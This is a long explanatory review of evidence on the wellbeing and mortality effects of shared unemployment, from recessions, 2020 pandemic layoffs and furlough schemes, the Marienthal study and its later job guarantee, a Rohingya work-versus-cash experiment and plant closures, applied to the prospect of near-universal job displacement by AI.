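In many countries, fewer people die when unemployment rises. *Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes* (2007), an earlier version of Sullivan and von Wachter's paper, describes the classic study by the economist Christopher Ruhm. He compared American states over time and found that death rates fell when a state's unemployment rate rose. Fewer accidents accounted for about a quarter of the predicted fall, and fewer deaths from preventable causes such as heart and liver disease accounted for about 40%. People may drive less, smoke less and have more time to look after themselves.

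This is consistent with the closure studies, because most people keep their jobs in a recession. In a hypothetical region with 100,000 workers, 4 in every 1,000 normally die each year, or 400 in total. In a recession, 5,000 of them lose their jobs and their risk of death rises by half, so deaths in this group rise from 20 to 30. The other 95,000 work less overtime and drive on quieter roads, so their risk falls by 5% and their deaths fall from 380 to 361. Total deaths fall to 391, even though job loss raised the risk for those laid off.

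If 80,000 of the workers lost their jobs and the two risks changed by the same percentages, there would be 160 more deaths among the displaced and 4 fewer among the remaining workers, raising the total to 556. Lower death rates in recessions are therefore not evidence that near-universal displacement would be good for people's health.

Data on individuals support this account. Avendano and colleagues cite studies, mostly American, in which losing a job raised a person's own risk of death, while living through a recession lowered it. Some of these studies suggest that deaths rise among the unemployed and fall among people with jobs. In Finland, Avendano and colleagues found that regional unemployment had no consistent effect on deaths after they accounted for people's own job losses. In one version of their analysis, men's deaths fell by about 2% for each percentage point rise in unemployment.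 In another, deaths among the most educated men rose by 7% per point during the recession, but this increase disappeared when they measured the economy by the share of people in work. Deaths do not always fall when a local economy shrinks. For example, overdose deaths rose across whole American counties after car plants closed.

Some of the health benefits of a recession might grow if AI did most of the work. Hardly anyone would commute or have an accident at work, and people would have far more time to exercise and sleep. The drop in accidental deaths among displaced Dutch men shows that such benefits can reach people who have lost their jobs. But that drop was much smaller than the increase in their deaths from other causes.

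Sullivan and von Wachter have another explanation for why death rates seem to fall in recessions but rise among displaced workers. A recession barely reduces the typical worker's lifetime income and gives them a little more free time. The displaced men in Pennsylvania lost a large part of their lifetime income and gained little free time, because most were soon working again for lower pay. People who lost their jobs to AI but kept their full income would gain free time without the financial loss. If this explanation is right, their long-run death rate might hardly rise, or might even fall. But the Danish and Dutch deaths in the first year suggest that the transition could still be dangerous, especially for men who already had heart disease or a drinking problem.

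## What the pandemic layoffs showed

Between March and April 2020, the US unemployment rate jumped from 4.4% to almost 15%. Everyone knew that the pandemic had emptied restaurants, hotels and shops, so hardly anyone could blame the sudden job losses on laziness. One laid-off worker quoted in *Perceptions of pandemic resume gaps* (Bateson, 2023) said, "It feels like you have permission to be unemployed."

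Many governments also replaced more lost income than usual. Australia doubled its unemployment benefit, raising it for a single person from about three quarters of the minimum wage to more than the minimum wage. The US government gave unemployed people an extra $600 a week for four months. Britain introduced *furlough*, in which employers kept workers on their books without giving them work, and the state covered up to 80% of their wages. The scheme ran from March 2020 to September 2021, according to *Pre-pandemic socio-economic status and changes in employment during the first lockdown (2020)*.

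The layoffs of 2020 were sudden, widely shared and not the workers' fault, and they came with a decent income. That is close to what Balwit and Hauskeller have in mind, so if they are right, losing a job in 2020 should have hurt much less than it usually does.

### What people thought of the unemployed

*Unemployment, Employability and COVID19* (Suomi, Schofield and Butterworth, 2020) compares the stigma of unemployment before and during the pandemic. The researchers ran an experiment in Australia in November 2018, then repeated it during the lockdown of May and June 2020 with new participants from the same online panel. Participants read a short description of a fictional person and rated that person's character and suitability for work. The researchers randomly varied one sentence to make the person a sales assistant, a sales assistant on the minimum wage, unemployed, or unemployed and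 receiving benefits. The comparison uses 260 people from the first survey and 670 from the second.

In 2018, participants rated unemployed characters 0.57 points lower than employed ones, averaged over 14 measures with five-point or seven-point scales. In 2020, the gap was 0.26. It narrowed mainly because ratings of unemployed characters rose, while ratings of employed characters hardly changed. Participants in 2020 saw benefit recipients as more conscientious, and as better potential workers and bosses, than participants in 2018 had.

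The results for guilt and shame were different. Compared with participants in 2018, those in 2020 thought that *employed* characters should feel more guilt and shame, while answers about unemployed characters were about the same. In the Australian National University's *Welfare stigma* (2020), Suomi compares this to survivors' guilt.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because only about 65 people read each description in 2018. The gap for benefit recipients could have shrunk by as little as about a tenth or have nearly disappeared. Participants in 2020 were on average nine years older than those in 2018 and much more likely to be out of work (39% against 21%), although Suomi and colleagues adjusted for both differences.

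The descriptions gave no reason for the character's unemployment. Participants in 2020 may have blamed the pandemic, and if so, they might have been no kinder about someone who had been out of work for years. The Australian government had also made benefits more generous and stopped requiring claimants to report to welfare services, which may have made claiming seem less shameful. But participants thought no better of a character who received the special coronavirus supplement than of one on ordinary benefits.

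Bateson's experiment is less encouraging. In July 2021, 974 American adults chose one of three fictional applicants for a restaurant server job, then one of three for a hotel front desk job. Bateson randomly varied what the applicants had done since the pandemic began.

| What the applicant had done | How often participants chose them |
|---|---|
| Worked throughout | 38.5% |
| Been unemployed throughout | 31.2% |
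| Lost jobs, found work and lost it again | 32.0% |
| Stopped work to supervise children's online schooling | 31.5% |

A gap in employment therefore reduced an applicant's chances by almost a fifth, whatever the reason for it. Participants also thought less of applicants who had been out of work, beyond any preference employers might reasonably have for recent practice. They were about 50% more likely to call applicants "hardworking" if they had worked throughout than if they had been unemployed since April 2020. Participants who had hired people before gave similar answers. Participants who had themselves lost a job or income in the pandemic were no more forgiving, and may have been slightly harsher.

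Both experiments show that some stigma remained during the pandemic. Their results seem to conflict on whether it fell, but Bateson had no results from before 2020, so Americans may have judged employment gaps even more harshly then. Timing could also explain the difference. Suomi and colleagues surveyed Australians during a lockdown, whereas American hotels and restaurants were very short of staff by July 2021. Bateson's participants may have thought that anyone who really wanted a hotel job could have found one by then.

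If so, people excuse joblessness only while jobs are scarce, so those who lost their jobs early in a gradual transition would not benefit.

### Whether unemployment hurt less

The gap in life satisfaction between people with and without jobs does not seem to have shrunk. Cotofan, De Neve and colleagues (2021), in *Work and Well-being during COVID-19*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, analysed 363,768 survey responses from 29 large economies between April 2020 and January 2021. People with jobs rated their lives at 6.4 out of 10 on average, and unemployed people at 5.2. After adjustment for things like age, health and trust in government, the unemployed were 1.3 points less satisfied than full-time workers.

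The 2017 edition of the same report put the gap at 0.6 points worldwide, 1.11 in Western Europe and 1.31 in North America. The 29 economies include India, Brazil and Mexico as well as rich countries, so if unemployment hurt as much as usual in 2020, the gap should have been between the worldwide figure and the two regional ones. It was at the top of that range. The surveys covered different countries and people, so this doesn't prove that unemployment hurt more than usual, but it gives no sign that it hurt less.

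Unemployed people were also more distressed than full-time workers, scoring 0.4 standard deviations worse on four questions about depression, anxiety, worry and loss of interest. The pooled estimate for mental health before the pandemic was about half that, but it came from studies that followed people over time, which usually find smaller differences.

These comparisons have two important weaknesses. People who were already unhappy may have been more likely to lose their jobs. The unemployed must also have included many people who had been out of work since before the pandemic, and who therefore couldn't blame it for losing their jobs.

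Smaller studies from the first months of the pandemic also found that people without work were in worse mental health. *Psychological impact of the state of emergency over COVID-19 for non-permanent workers* followed 2,351 Japanese workers from spring to early summer 2020 and linked unemployment to higher depression scores. *Employment Uncertainty and Mental Health During the COVID-19 Pandemic* covered 3,810 people in Norway, Britain, the United States and Australia. Those who had jobs or had retired were in better mental health, by 0.23 to 0.67 standard deviations.

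Retired people also had no job and were living under the same restrictions. Their result fits the evidence that being out of work hurts less when nobody expects you to have a job, though retirees also had pensions that the pandemic didn't threaten. The researchers recruited participants through social media, so they may not be typical.

Germany has much better data from before the pandemic. Schmidtke, Hetschko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Worker Well-Being Adapt to a Pandemic?*, used a phone app to survey the same people every month from December 2018 to December 2020. These people had registered as jobseekers before the pandemic, often because they expected to lose their jobs, but 83% were employed when it began. The study therefore shows how the pandemic affected workers and how that compares with the usual effect of unemployment, but not whether losing a job hurt less in 2020 than in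 2019.

| Measure | Change in the first month of lockdown | Usual change on becoming unemployed, from earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Depression score | Up 28% of a standard deviation | Up 40% of a standard deviation |
| Life satisfaction, 0 to 100 | Down 1.4 points | Down 5 points for women, 8 for men |

The pandemic and lockdown lowered workers' life satisfaction far less than losing a job usually does. The fall lasted two weeks, and depression scores returned to normal within four months.

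Some of these workers were in a position rather like shared joblessness. Under *Kurzarbeit*, or short-time work, German employers can cut people's hours, sometimes to zero, while the state replaces much of the lost pay. The number of short-time workers rose from 440,000 in February 2020 to almost 6 million in April, about 18% of employees, excluding those in marginal jobs. Many others were in the same position, they had an obvious excuse for working less, and they officially still had jobs.

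People on short-time work still did worse than other workers. In the second month of lockdown, their life satisfaction fell by about 2 points more on a 100-point scale, which is between a quarter and two fifths of the usual effect of becoming unemployed. Their job satisfaction fell by about 6 points more. Schmidtke and colleagues suspect that short-time work made people fear for their jobs, since employers use it when business is bad.

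IAB-Forum's *Younger and less satisfied?* (2023) describes similar results from another German panel, run by the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency. Individual workers became less satisfied with their lives when they started short-time work. The panel began in May 2020, so it has no pre-pandemic baseline, and it covers workers rather than the unemployed.

None of these studies followed people into unemployment both before and during the pandemic, which would be the best way to find out whether the penalty had changed. The optimists may still be right that shared, blameless job loss hurt people less than it otherwise would have, but any such benefit was too small to show up in the overall gap between people with and without jobs.

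### Furlough and the value of full pay

British employers furloughed workers in 11.7 million jobs, according to *Predictors of psychological well-being during imposed prolonged absence from work*. Some employers topped up the state's contribution so that their workers lost no income. Researchers can therefore study what happened to people who stopped work on full pay at the same time as millions of others.

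Cotofan and colleagues used a weekly British survey that began in April 2020 to follow people in the four weeks before and after they stopped working. Life satisfaction never fell by more than 6% among people on furlough who lost no income. It fell by 10% among those who lost some income on furlough, and by 21% among those who stopped working without furlough. For someone who normally rates their life at 7, that means drops of about 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5 points. Only the fully paid group had recovered to its earlier level after four weeks.

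The pattern suggests that money helped, but not that only money mattered. People who stopped working without furlough had lost their connection to an employer as well as their pay. Employers that could afford to pay their staff in full were probably also more stable, so their workers had less reason to worry about their jobs. Most of the differences between the three groups were within the margin of error.

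In a fixed-effects estimate, being on furlough with full pay lowered life satisfaction by 0.38 points compared with continuing to work. This weakens the optimists' case, because these people had lost no money, had nothing to be ashamed of and still had jobs. But the drop was only about a third of the usual gap between unemployed people and full-time workers in Western Europe, and it may partly reflect the difficulty of enjoying time off during a lockdown.

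In Sweden, furlough seems to have done less harm than losing a job. *Job loss and job instability during the COVID-19 pandemic*, by Blomqvist, Högnäs and colleagues, linked worse mental health to losing a job and to working for an employer that was cutting staff, but found no such link for furlough. This fits the view that keeping a job protects people even when they are not working, or that they can cope with time off if they expect to go back.

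*The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme and Mental Health Among Older Workers* (Di Gessa and Zaninotto, 2022) used data on people in England from 2018–19. Among those aged 52 to 67, the link between disrupted employment and changes in mental health also depended on their previous jobs, including how many hours they had worked and how physical and stressful the work had been.

Some people even felt better while off work. *Effects of the Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme (Furlough) on Lifestyle Health-Related Behaviors* covers 91 British truck drivers, 44 of them on furlough. The furloughed drivers slept longer, spent more time in nature and became less anxious. Once they were driving again, their anxiety returned to its earlier level and their chronic fatigue got worse. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that how people fare when they stop working depends on how the job was affecting them.

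How people filled their time may also have mattered. In *Predictors of psychological well-being*, furloughed workers who had more to do at home reported better psychological wellbeing, while those who faced more emotional demands at home were less satisfied with their lives. The first result fits Jahoda's theory, but people who already felt well may have taken on more.

### What extra benefits did

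The United States mostly sent money to people who had lost their jobs, while Germany and Britain mostly paid employers to keep workers on. Cotofan and colleagues compared average wellbeing in the three countries. Americans were more satisfied with their lives than Germans in April 2020, but 0.2 points less satisfied by September. Over the same period, an index of negative feelings rose by 10% in the United States and 6% in Britain, and fell by 2% in Germany.

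Cotofan and colleagues take this as a sign that saving jobs may be better for wellbeing than replacing incomes, but they stress that the comparison can't show cause and effect. The averages include people who never lost a job, and the US had a severe second wave of infections that summer while European countries were recovering from their first. Americans might have been even unhappier without the extra $600 a week.

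A better test of the money's effect would compare unemployed people in American states with more and less generous benefits, before and after the amounts changed. Even then, the more generous states may have differed from the others in infections, restrictions and job markets.

In the German IAB panel, people with higher incomes were more satisfied with their lives, but short-term changes in a person's income were not significantly related to changes in their satisfaction. However, the panel covers workers in a country where most people kept their jobs and much of their pay, so it is weak evidence about unemployed Americans who could suddenly pay the rent.

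### What else was happening in 2020

The virus could make unemployment look more harmful than it was. Restaurants and hotels laid people off when and where infections were spreading, and infections made people unhappy even if they kept their jobs. In the IAB panel, infection rates and living without a partner seemed to matter more for life satisfaction than economic circumstances. Cotofan and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing people in the same country and week and adjusting for whether anyone in their household had tested positive, but they could not adjust for how frightened people were.

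Lockdowns probably made being out of work harder. In the German diary study, free time had made up for the lower moods of the unemployed, but in 2020 lockdowns banned many ways of enjoying it. German workers' satisfaction with their leisure fell by about 4 points out of 100 in each lockdown. Isolation also made being out of work harder. In Britain, being unable to work lowered life satisfaction by 0.38 points among people who often felt lonely and by 0.28 among those who rarely did.

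People with jobs were unhappier as well, which should have narrowed the gap. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* cites a large fall in British life satisfaction in March 2020 that was slow to reverse. In a separate weekly poll, the share of British workers who had felt happy in the past week dropped to 38% among white-collar workers and 34% among blue-collar workers, and took until August to recover almost fully. If workers were less happy than usual and the gap was still as wide, unemployed people must have been less happy too.

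American workers are an exception. Their ratings of happiness at work on the job site Indeed rose in March and April 2020, as millions of people were losing their jobs, then fell to their lowest point of the year in the autumn. People who still had jobs may have felt lucky compared with those who had lost theirs, which would support the idea that comparison affects wellbeing. But Cotofan and colleagues point out that the least happy workers may have lost their jobs first, and people choose whether to post a review.

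Expecting to return to work must have made 2020 easier for many people. *Predictors of psychological well-being* found that furloughed workers who felt less secure in their jobs were more anxious. Cotofan and colleagues found that unemployment hurt young people less than older ones. They suggest that the young expected jobs to come back after the pandemic, while a laid-off 50-year-old may have doubted that anyone would hire them.

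Finally, the *financial support was temporary*. The higher American benefits had an end date, and British employers could at first furlough workers for only three months, although the scheme eventually lasted a year and a half. People had more money than unemployed people usually do, but they couldn't count on it continuing. On Fryer's view, this would have limited how much it helped.

### How closely 2020 resembled near-universal displacement

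The pandemic layoffs resembled near-universal displacement most closely in their cause, which was outside workers' control. They are a weaker guide to what happens when most people are out of work, because most workers still had work. Worldwide, working hours fell by 17.3% in the second quarter of 2020, equivalent to 495 million full-time jobs. In rich countries, the OECD put labour underutilisation at 17% for the year, including people who had jobs but wanted more hours.

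| | Pandemic layoffs | Near-universal displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for losing work | Outside the worker's control | Outside the worker's control |
| Speed | Weeks | Possibly years, one occupation at a time |
| People without work | A large minority | Most adults |
| Prospect of returning | Good for many people | Almost none |
| Income | Unusually generous in some countries, but temporary | Depends on who controls the gains from AI |
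| Ways to spend free time | Severely restricted | No restrictions |
| Danger to health from outside | A new virus | None in particular |

Most people who were out of work in 2020 also kept thinking of themselves as waiters, pilots or shop assistants. Many furloughed workers still had a contract and colleagues to message. They didn't have to decide who they were without their jobs, because they expected to get them back.

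The people who had stopped looking for work may be a better guide. In most countries their numbers grew faster than the number of officially unemployed. Cotofan and colleagues found that they were 0.7 points less satisfied than full-time workers, compared with 1.3 points for the unemployed. Stopping the search may help, but the group also included people who had never wanted a job, and parents who had left work during the pandemic and could spend more time with their children. Among people out of the labour force, those with children at home lost less life satisfaction than those without.

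## Communities where nearly everyone lost work

The Austrian village of Marienthal grew up around a textile factory that shut down in stages between July 1929 and February 1930. *Marienthal*, a study by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel first published in 1933, found that 367 of the village's 478 families had nobody in work in the winter of 1931–32. Another 93 still had at least one earner, such as the postman or someone with a job in Vienna, and the other 18 lived on pensions or allowances.

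Marienthal comes much closer to near-universal displacement than the German states or the pandemic economies. Almost everyone there was jobless, and they had all watched the factory close. If sharing the loss removes most of the harm, these people should have coped fairly well. But they were also living on about a quarter of their normal wages, so the village can't show how people fare when they are jobless together but have enough money.

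### Marienthal after the factory closed

The research team spent about 120 working days in the village, and one psychologist lived there for six weeks. The team handed out clothes, gave free medical consultations and taught dressmaking so that the villagers would accept them. They collected life histories, diaries, meal records, library records and sheets on which people recorded how they had spent a day, but they had no wellbeing questionnaires.

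They used this to sort families into four groups. *Unbroken* families still made plans and looked for work. *Resigned* families kept their homes in order and looked after their children, but had no plans and expected nothing. Families *in despair* also kept their homes in order, but thought that nothing they did would help. *Apathetic* families had stopped trying and neglected their homes and children. The team classed 23% of the village as unbroken, 70% as resigned, and 7% as either in despair or apathetic.

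These percentages are rough. The team classified only 100 families in detail, chosen because they needed help most, and found 16 unbroken, 48 resigned, 11 in despair and 25 apathetic. They believed these included every family in the village that had broken down, and judged that the rest were split between unbroken and resigned in about the same ratio, one to three. But families in less need may have been more hopeful. About 60 people had emigrated since 1930, most of them under 40, and they were probably among the more energetic. Lazarsfeld later admitted that the team had developed its categories intuitively and never checked them properly.

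Resigned people weren't always miserable. One December evening, men at the Workmen's Club entertained each other with tall stories. They might have rated their mood quite highly just then, even though they had lost any sense that the future was worth planning for.

They also did less, even when it cost them almost nothing:

| Activity | Change | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Library loans, 1929–31 | Down 49% | The library had abolished its borrowing fee |
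| Subscriptions to a serious socialist newspaper, 1927–30 | Down 60% | Special low price for the unemployed |
| Subscriptions to a lighter socialist newspaper | Down 27% | More than twice as expensive |
| Membership of the Social Democratic Party, 1927–31 | Down 33% | Nominal fee for the unemployed |
| Membership of the cremation society, 1927–31 | Up 19% | Saved families the cost of a funeral |

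Some of these declines may have begun before the factory closed, since most of the figures start in 1927. But the people who still used the library borrowed half as many books as before, even though it had recently acquired the books of a neighbouring village. Almost everyone had time to look after the park the village had once been proud of, but nobody did.

Men found it especially hard to fill their days. On their time sheets they could account for getting up, eating and going to bed, but not for much in between. One man described the end of his morning with "In the meantime midday comes around." Most men no longer carried a watch. The team hid at a window and watched people walk down the main street. Of 68 men, 46 stopped at least twice on the way, compared with 5 of 32 women.

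Women still had children to look after and clothes to mend, but many wanted to go back to the factory, and not just for the wages. One 29-year-old said that someone stuck at home "isn't really alive". This fits Jahoda's later view that jobs provide several different benefits, since the women still had plenty of structure and activity but missed the company.

### How much of this was poverty

Marienthal was very poor. Of 41 families who recorded their meals for a week, 28 ate meat once or not at all, and most of the meat was horse. A teacher checked the packed lunches of 38 schoolchildren on the day before relief payments, and half of the children had dry bread or nothing. Two days later, after the payments, only two did.

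Families' attitudes followed their income. After adjusting for family size, unbroken families had an average of 34 schillings a month per person, resigned families 30, families in despair 25 and apathetic families 19. Five schillings determined whether a family could buy sugar, or mend the shoes its children needed for school. Jahoda and colleagues expected more families to break down as their relief ran out.

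Apathy could also have caused some of the poverty, because a few families became destitute after the father started drinking or ran away. But relief depended mostly on a person's past wages, family size and time out of work, so apathy is unlikely to explain most of the pattern. A bigger limitation is that all these families were poor. Across the whole village, families on relief had about 42 schillings a month per person, more than even the unbroken group had, probably because the income comparison covers the 100 families in greatest need. The comparison suggests that destitution makes joblessness much worse, but not that a comfortable income would make it harmless.

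People seem to have recovered partly from the shock even as they became poorer. They reacted most desperately at the beginning, when they still had savings and decent clothes. The Theatre Club put on only four productions in 1929, when people thought they were going to starve, but ten in 1930. Several sports clubs also collapsed and then started up again.

The relief system also kept people idle. Anyone who did paid work, however little, could lose their benefits. One man lost his for earning a little money with a mouth organ, and a woman lost hers for delivering milk in return for some of the milk. This is closer to Fryer's idea of lost agency than to a lack of money, because people had time and sometimes ideas for using it, but risked their benefits if they acted on them. A basic income that people could keep while earning would avoid this problem.

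### Whether being jobless together helped

The Marienthal researchers thought unemployment was probably easier to bear when nearly everyone shared it. They found none of the extreme symptoms that others had seen among German vagrants, and suggested that a close village might hold together for longer. They also thought that despair might set in at a higher income where only some people had lost their jobs, because people compare themselves with those around them. This is the modest version of the optimists' argument, made more than 90 years ago. But the researchers pointed out that they had no similar study of a partly unemployed village to compare with Marienthal.

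Some details suggest that unemployment was easier to bear when it was shared. When the layoffs began, one woman thought her husband was "the only one who couldn't find work" and kept sending him out to look. That pressure presumably eased once she realised everyone was in the same position. Fights between political parties also became rarer, and neighbours often fed each other's children.

But they also resented neighbours who seemed to be getting slightly more, even though they shared the same misfortune, and reported each other. The authorities received 9 anonymous complaints in 1928–29 about people working while on relief, and 28 in 1930–31. Of the later complaints, 21 were unfounded.

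Joblessness also became a kind of identity. When the time sheets asked for an occupation, 52% wrote "unemployed". Men between 21 and 50 were much less likely than others to give their old trade. Unlike retirement in Hetschko and colleagues' theory, this identity came with no standards for people to meet.

The villagers could also still compare themselves with people outside Marienthal. Vienna was just over half an hour by train from the nearest station, and many of them had once gone there every week. In a school essay, Marienthal's children asked for Christmas presents that cost 12 schillings on average, compared with 36 in the surrounding villages. Even so, 69% of Marienthal's children received less than they had asked for. The adults may have had less reason to envy people nearby, because local factories paid some workers less than others received on relief.

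Jahoda went back in late 1933, after an authoritarian government had started a work scheme. She opposed the regime but supported the scheme because she thought only work could overcome the resignation she had seen.

### A job guarantee in the same place

Marienthal is now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl. In a trial there between October 2020 and March 2024, the Austrian employment service offered a job to everyone who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner helped to design and evaluate the trial, which they describe in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

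Participants first had about eight weeks of training. Some then took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most joined a new social enterprise, whose work included carpentry, gardening, childcare and refurbishing the local museum. The jobs paid at least the minimum wage for the occupation, which was about €1,500 a month for full-time work. The organisers adapted the jobs to people's health and interests. People could refuse a job without losing their benefits, but everyone who was offered one after the training accepted.

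Kasy and Lehner matched the first 62 participants into similar pairs, then randomly chose one of each pair to start work four months earlier than the other. In February 2021, they compared the people who had started with those still waiting. The early group had €1,280 a month on average, €392 more than the waiting group. The table shows how much better the early group did on several other measures, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

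| Measure | Gain in points | Chance of a gain this large if the programme had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 15 | 3% |
| Less financial strain | 20 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition | 14 | 3% |
| Activity | 11 | 6% |
| Social contact | 9 | 12% |
| Collective purpose | 6 | 16% |
| Time structure | 5 | 17% |
| Fewer symptoms of depression | 5 | 31% |
| Fewer symptoms of anxiety | 5 | 31% |

The results support Jahoda in part. A single index combining financial strain and her five latent benefits rose by 11 points. Less financial strain accounts for almost a third of that increase, and better time structure for less than a tenth. Recognition, which optimists expect people to regain when nearly everyone is jobless, improved more than the other latent benefits. But with about 20 people surveyed in each group, the differences between the benefits could easily be due to chance.

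The gains seem to have lasted. A year later, participants still scored 13 points higher on the index than long-term unemployed people in similar towns, and rated their own social status 13 points higher. In the first survey, people still waiting for a job already rated their status about as highly as those who had one, and 11 points above people in the other towns. They had started training and knew that a job was coming, which may have been enough to change how they saw their position.

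Participants in the trial received a job and more money at the same time. No group received an extra €392 a month without working, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement in wellbeing came from the work. The first survey also took place during the pandemic, when having somewhere to go may have mattered more than usual.

A second limitation is that Marienthal's unemployment rate in 2020 was only around 5%, far lower than in 1931, so participants were leaving a small and probably stigmatised group to join the majority. A programme like this might help people less if all their neighbours were jobless too.

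The effect on health also looks small. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (2025) describes a larger programme that offered long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over up to two years of fully subsidised work. The programme greatly increased regular employment two years after it ended, but had no measurable short-run effect on health.

*Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) points out that the long-term unemployed may also gain more from a guaranteed job than other people would. The Austrian results may therefore not apply to everyone. Participants there had been out of work for an average of nearly five years over the previous decade. A displaced architect with friends and hobbies might need less help to fill her week than someone with that history.

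Until the end of 2022, public spending per participant was €388 a month higher than in the comparison towns, and participants' incomes were €390 higher, so the extra benefits cost little more than the extra cash.

### Work and cash in a refugee camp

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of work from those of money by randomly dividing 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh into three groups. One group received jobs, one received weekly cash payments of the same value without having to work, and a control group received neither.

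Bangladesh doesn't allow Rohingya refugees to take formal jobs, and restrictions on movement keep most of them from finding informal work in nearby towns, as Hussam and colleagues explain. Many therefore have nothing to do, and their neighbours are in the same position. Given these restrictions, nobody could reasonably think that a man in the camp was out of work because he was lazy.

The job improved psychosocial wellbeing substantially more than the same amount of cash did. In the 2021 version of the paper, cash alone produced no improvement, although the weekly payment was more than twice what participants had in savings when the study began. If stigma and self-blame caused nearly all the harm from joblessness that money doesn't fix, people with jobs and people with cash should have fared about equally well.

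The workers also valued the job for more than its pay. Although they were very poor, 66% said they were willing to continue temporarily without pay.

This is strong evidence that stigma alone doesn't explain the harm of unemployment, and stronger than anything from Marienthal, because the people without jobs had the same income as those with them. Other people's opinions may still have played a role. Jobs were so scarce in the camp that having one may have made participants feel lucky or important. If so, part of the benefit came from standing out from their neighbours, and it would shrink if everyone had the same kind of work.

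Work norms may have survived in the camp too. In the 2021 version, the benefits of work were concentrated among men, perhaps because men still felt that they should provide for their families, even though they weren't legally allowed to. If so, people can go on feeling that they ought to work in a place where hardly anyone does, which counts against the view that the norm would fade as soon as jobs disappeared. But women may have benefited less because they had more to do at home, like the women in Marienthal.

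The camp is a poor guide to a rich country in other ways. The refugees had fled their homes, couldn't travel freely, and had few ways to spend their time. A job probably adds much more to their lives than to the life of someone who can join a choir or visit friends abroad. The weekly payments also lasted only as long as the experiment, which makes them very different from a secure income for life. And the experiment measured the benefit of gaining a temporary job after a long time without one, which could be larger or smaller than the harm of losing a career.

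The refugees' willingness to work for free gives the optimistic view some support. If they valued the work itself that much, organised unpaid activity might provide many of the same benefits in a world without jobs. But their work was useful to someone, and an activity that existed only to keep people busy might not have the same effect.

### When a town loses its main employer

Joblessness can also harm people who never lost a job. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality in the United States* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2020) covers 112 manufacturing counties between 1999 and 2016. It compares changes in overdose deaths in the 29 counties where a car assembly plant closed nearby with changes in the counties where the plants stayed open.

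Five years after a closure, the counties that lost a plant had 8.6 more opioid deaths a year per 100,000 working-age adults than the comparison predicted, an 85% increase. The rise was largest among white men aged 18 to 34. Many were probably too young to have spent long at the plant, but they might have expected to work there one day. The closure took away their prospects, and perhaps also their fathers' wages and the shops and clubs those wages had supported.

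Most adults in these counties still worked, so joblessness was far from universal. Healthy people may also have moved away to find jobs, which would raise the death rate among those who stayed. And the closures happened while opioids were cheap and easy to get, so the same job losses might have done less damage in another country or decade. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a community protects its members when many of them lose their jobs together.

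Russia's one-industry towns resemble Marienthal more closely, because a single employer dominated each town and often provided housing, clinics and nurseries as well as jobs. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns in post-Soviet Russia* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people in 20 such towns about the lives and deaths of their relatives. Death rates among working-age men were 13% higher in towns that had privatised their industry quickly than in those that had done so slowly.

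Unemployment is only one possible reason. Fast privatisation could also have taken away people's pay, medical care or confidence that anyone was in charge, and the towns that privatised quickly may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The margin of error runs from 1% to 26%. But both groups of towns went through the same national collapse, so the comparison suggests that the speed of change matters. A sudden loss of work to AI might likewise do more harm than a slow one, even if both ended with the same number of people out of work.

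By contrast, another Russian study, *Well-being and unemployment in Russia in the 1990s* (Eggers, Gaddy and Graham, 2006), found that people were more satisfied with their lives in regions with higher unemployment. Each extra percentage point of unemployment went with a rise in satisfaction equivalent to 2% of people moving up one step on a five-step scale. Ten extra percentage points would therefore be worth about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, which is larger than most of the effects in the German studies and in the opposite direction. The economists think that people who saw others suffering lowered their standards for a good life.

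If they are right, this is some of the best evidence for the comparison argument. But unemployment was an unreliable measure of hardship in Russia in the 1990s. Many firms kept workers on their books and paid them months late or not at all, so a region with low unemployment could still have many people going without wages. Places where failing firms laid off workers may also have been recovering sooner. And if shared hardship lowers people's standards, they could rate their lives more highly without being any healthier, so satisfaction could rise even while more people die.

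### What separates the cases

The communities differed in almost everything that could affect how people cope without work:

| Case | Income | Comparison with others | Hope of a job | Things to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marienthal, 1931–32 | Fell by about three quarters | Jobless neighbours, but workers in Vienna and nearby villages | Very little | Clubs, a library and allotments, but no casual paid work |
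| Austrian job guarantee | Rose with the job | Mostly people with jobs | Guaranteed | Limited by the pandemic |
| Refugee camp | Very low, but equal in the job and cash groups | Mostly jobless refugees | Almost none outside the experiment | Very few |
| US counties after car plants closed | Many lost well-paid jobs | Many people with jobs | Often only in worse jobs or elsewhere | Few formal limits |
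| Russian one-industry towns | Often fell sharply or arrived late | Neighbours with similar troubles | Uncertain | Often depended on the main employer |

People in Marienthal and the camp had the least reason to feel inferior to their neighbours, yet they still missed work badly. That is hard to explain if unemployment hurts people mainly because they compare themselves with others. But both groups were also poor, with little hope and little freedom to change their situation, and Fryer would expect such people to be unhappy however many others shared their position.

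The camp experiment shows that an equal amount of cash doesn't replace a job for people who are already poor and confined. Marienthal shows that a library, a park and unlimited free time aren't enough for people who are hungry. Balwit and Hauskeller have in mind jobless people with both a secure income and the freedom to use their time as they like, and jobless people in neither place had both.

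## Can these findings be extended to permanent, economy-wide displacement?

The fullest attempt to apply this evidence to AI is a September 2026 review by Chan and colleagues. They suggest that if all of society stopped working, people's expectations about work could change radically, which would make being jobless less psychologically harmful. If AI displaced only some people, they expect that the norm to work would survive and fully affect those displaced.

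Their review is narrative, meaning that they chose and interpreted studies by judgement rather than by a fixed protocol. They searched academic databases, followed citations in both directions, looked for gaps and searched again. They gave priority to meta-analyses, natural experiments and studies that follow people over time. This approach suits a question that spans economics, psychology and sociology, but it makes studies with conflicting findings easier to miss, and they don't claim to cover any sub-question exhaustively.

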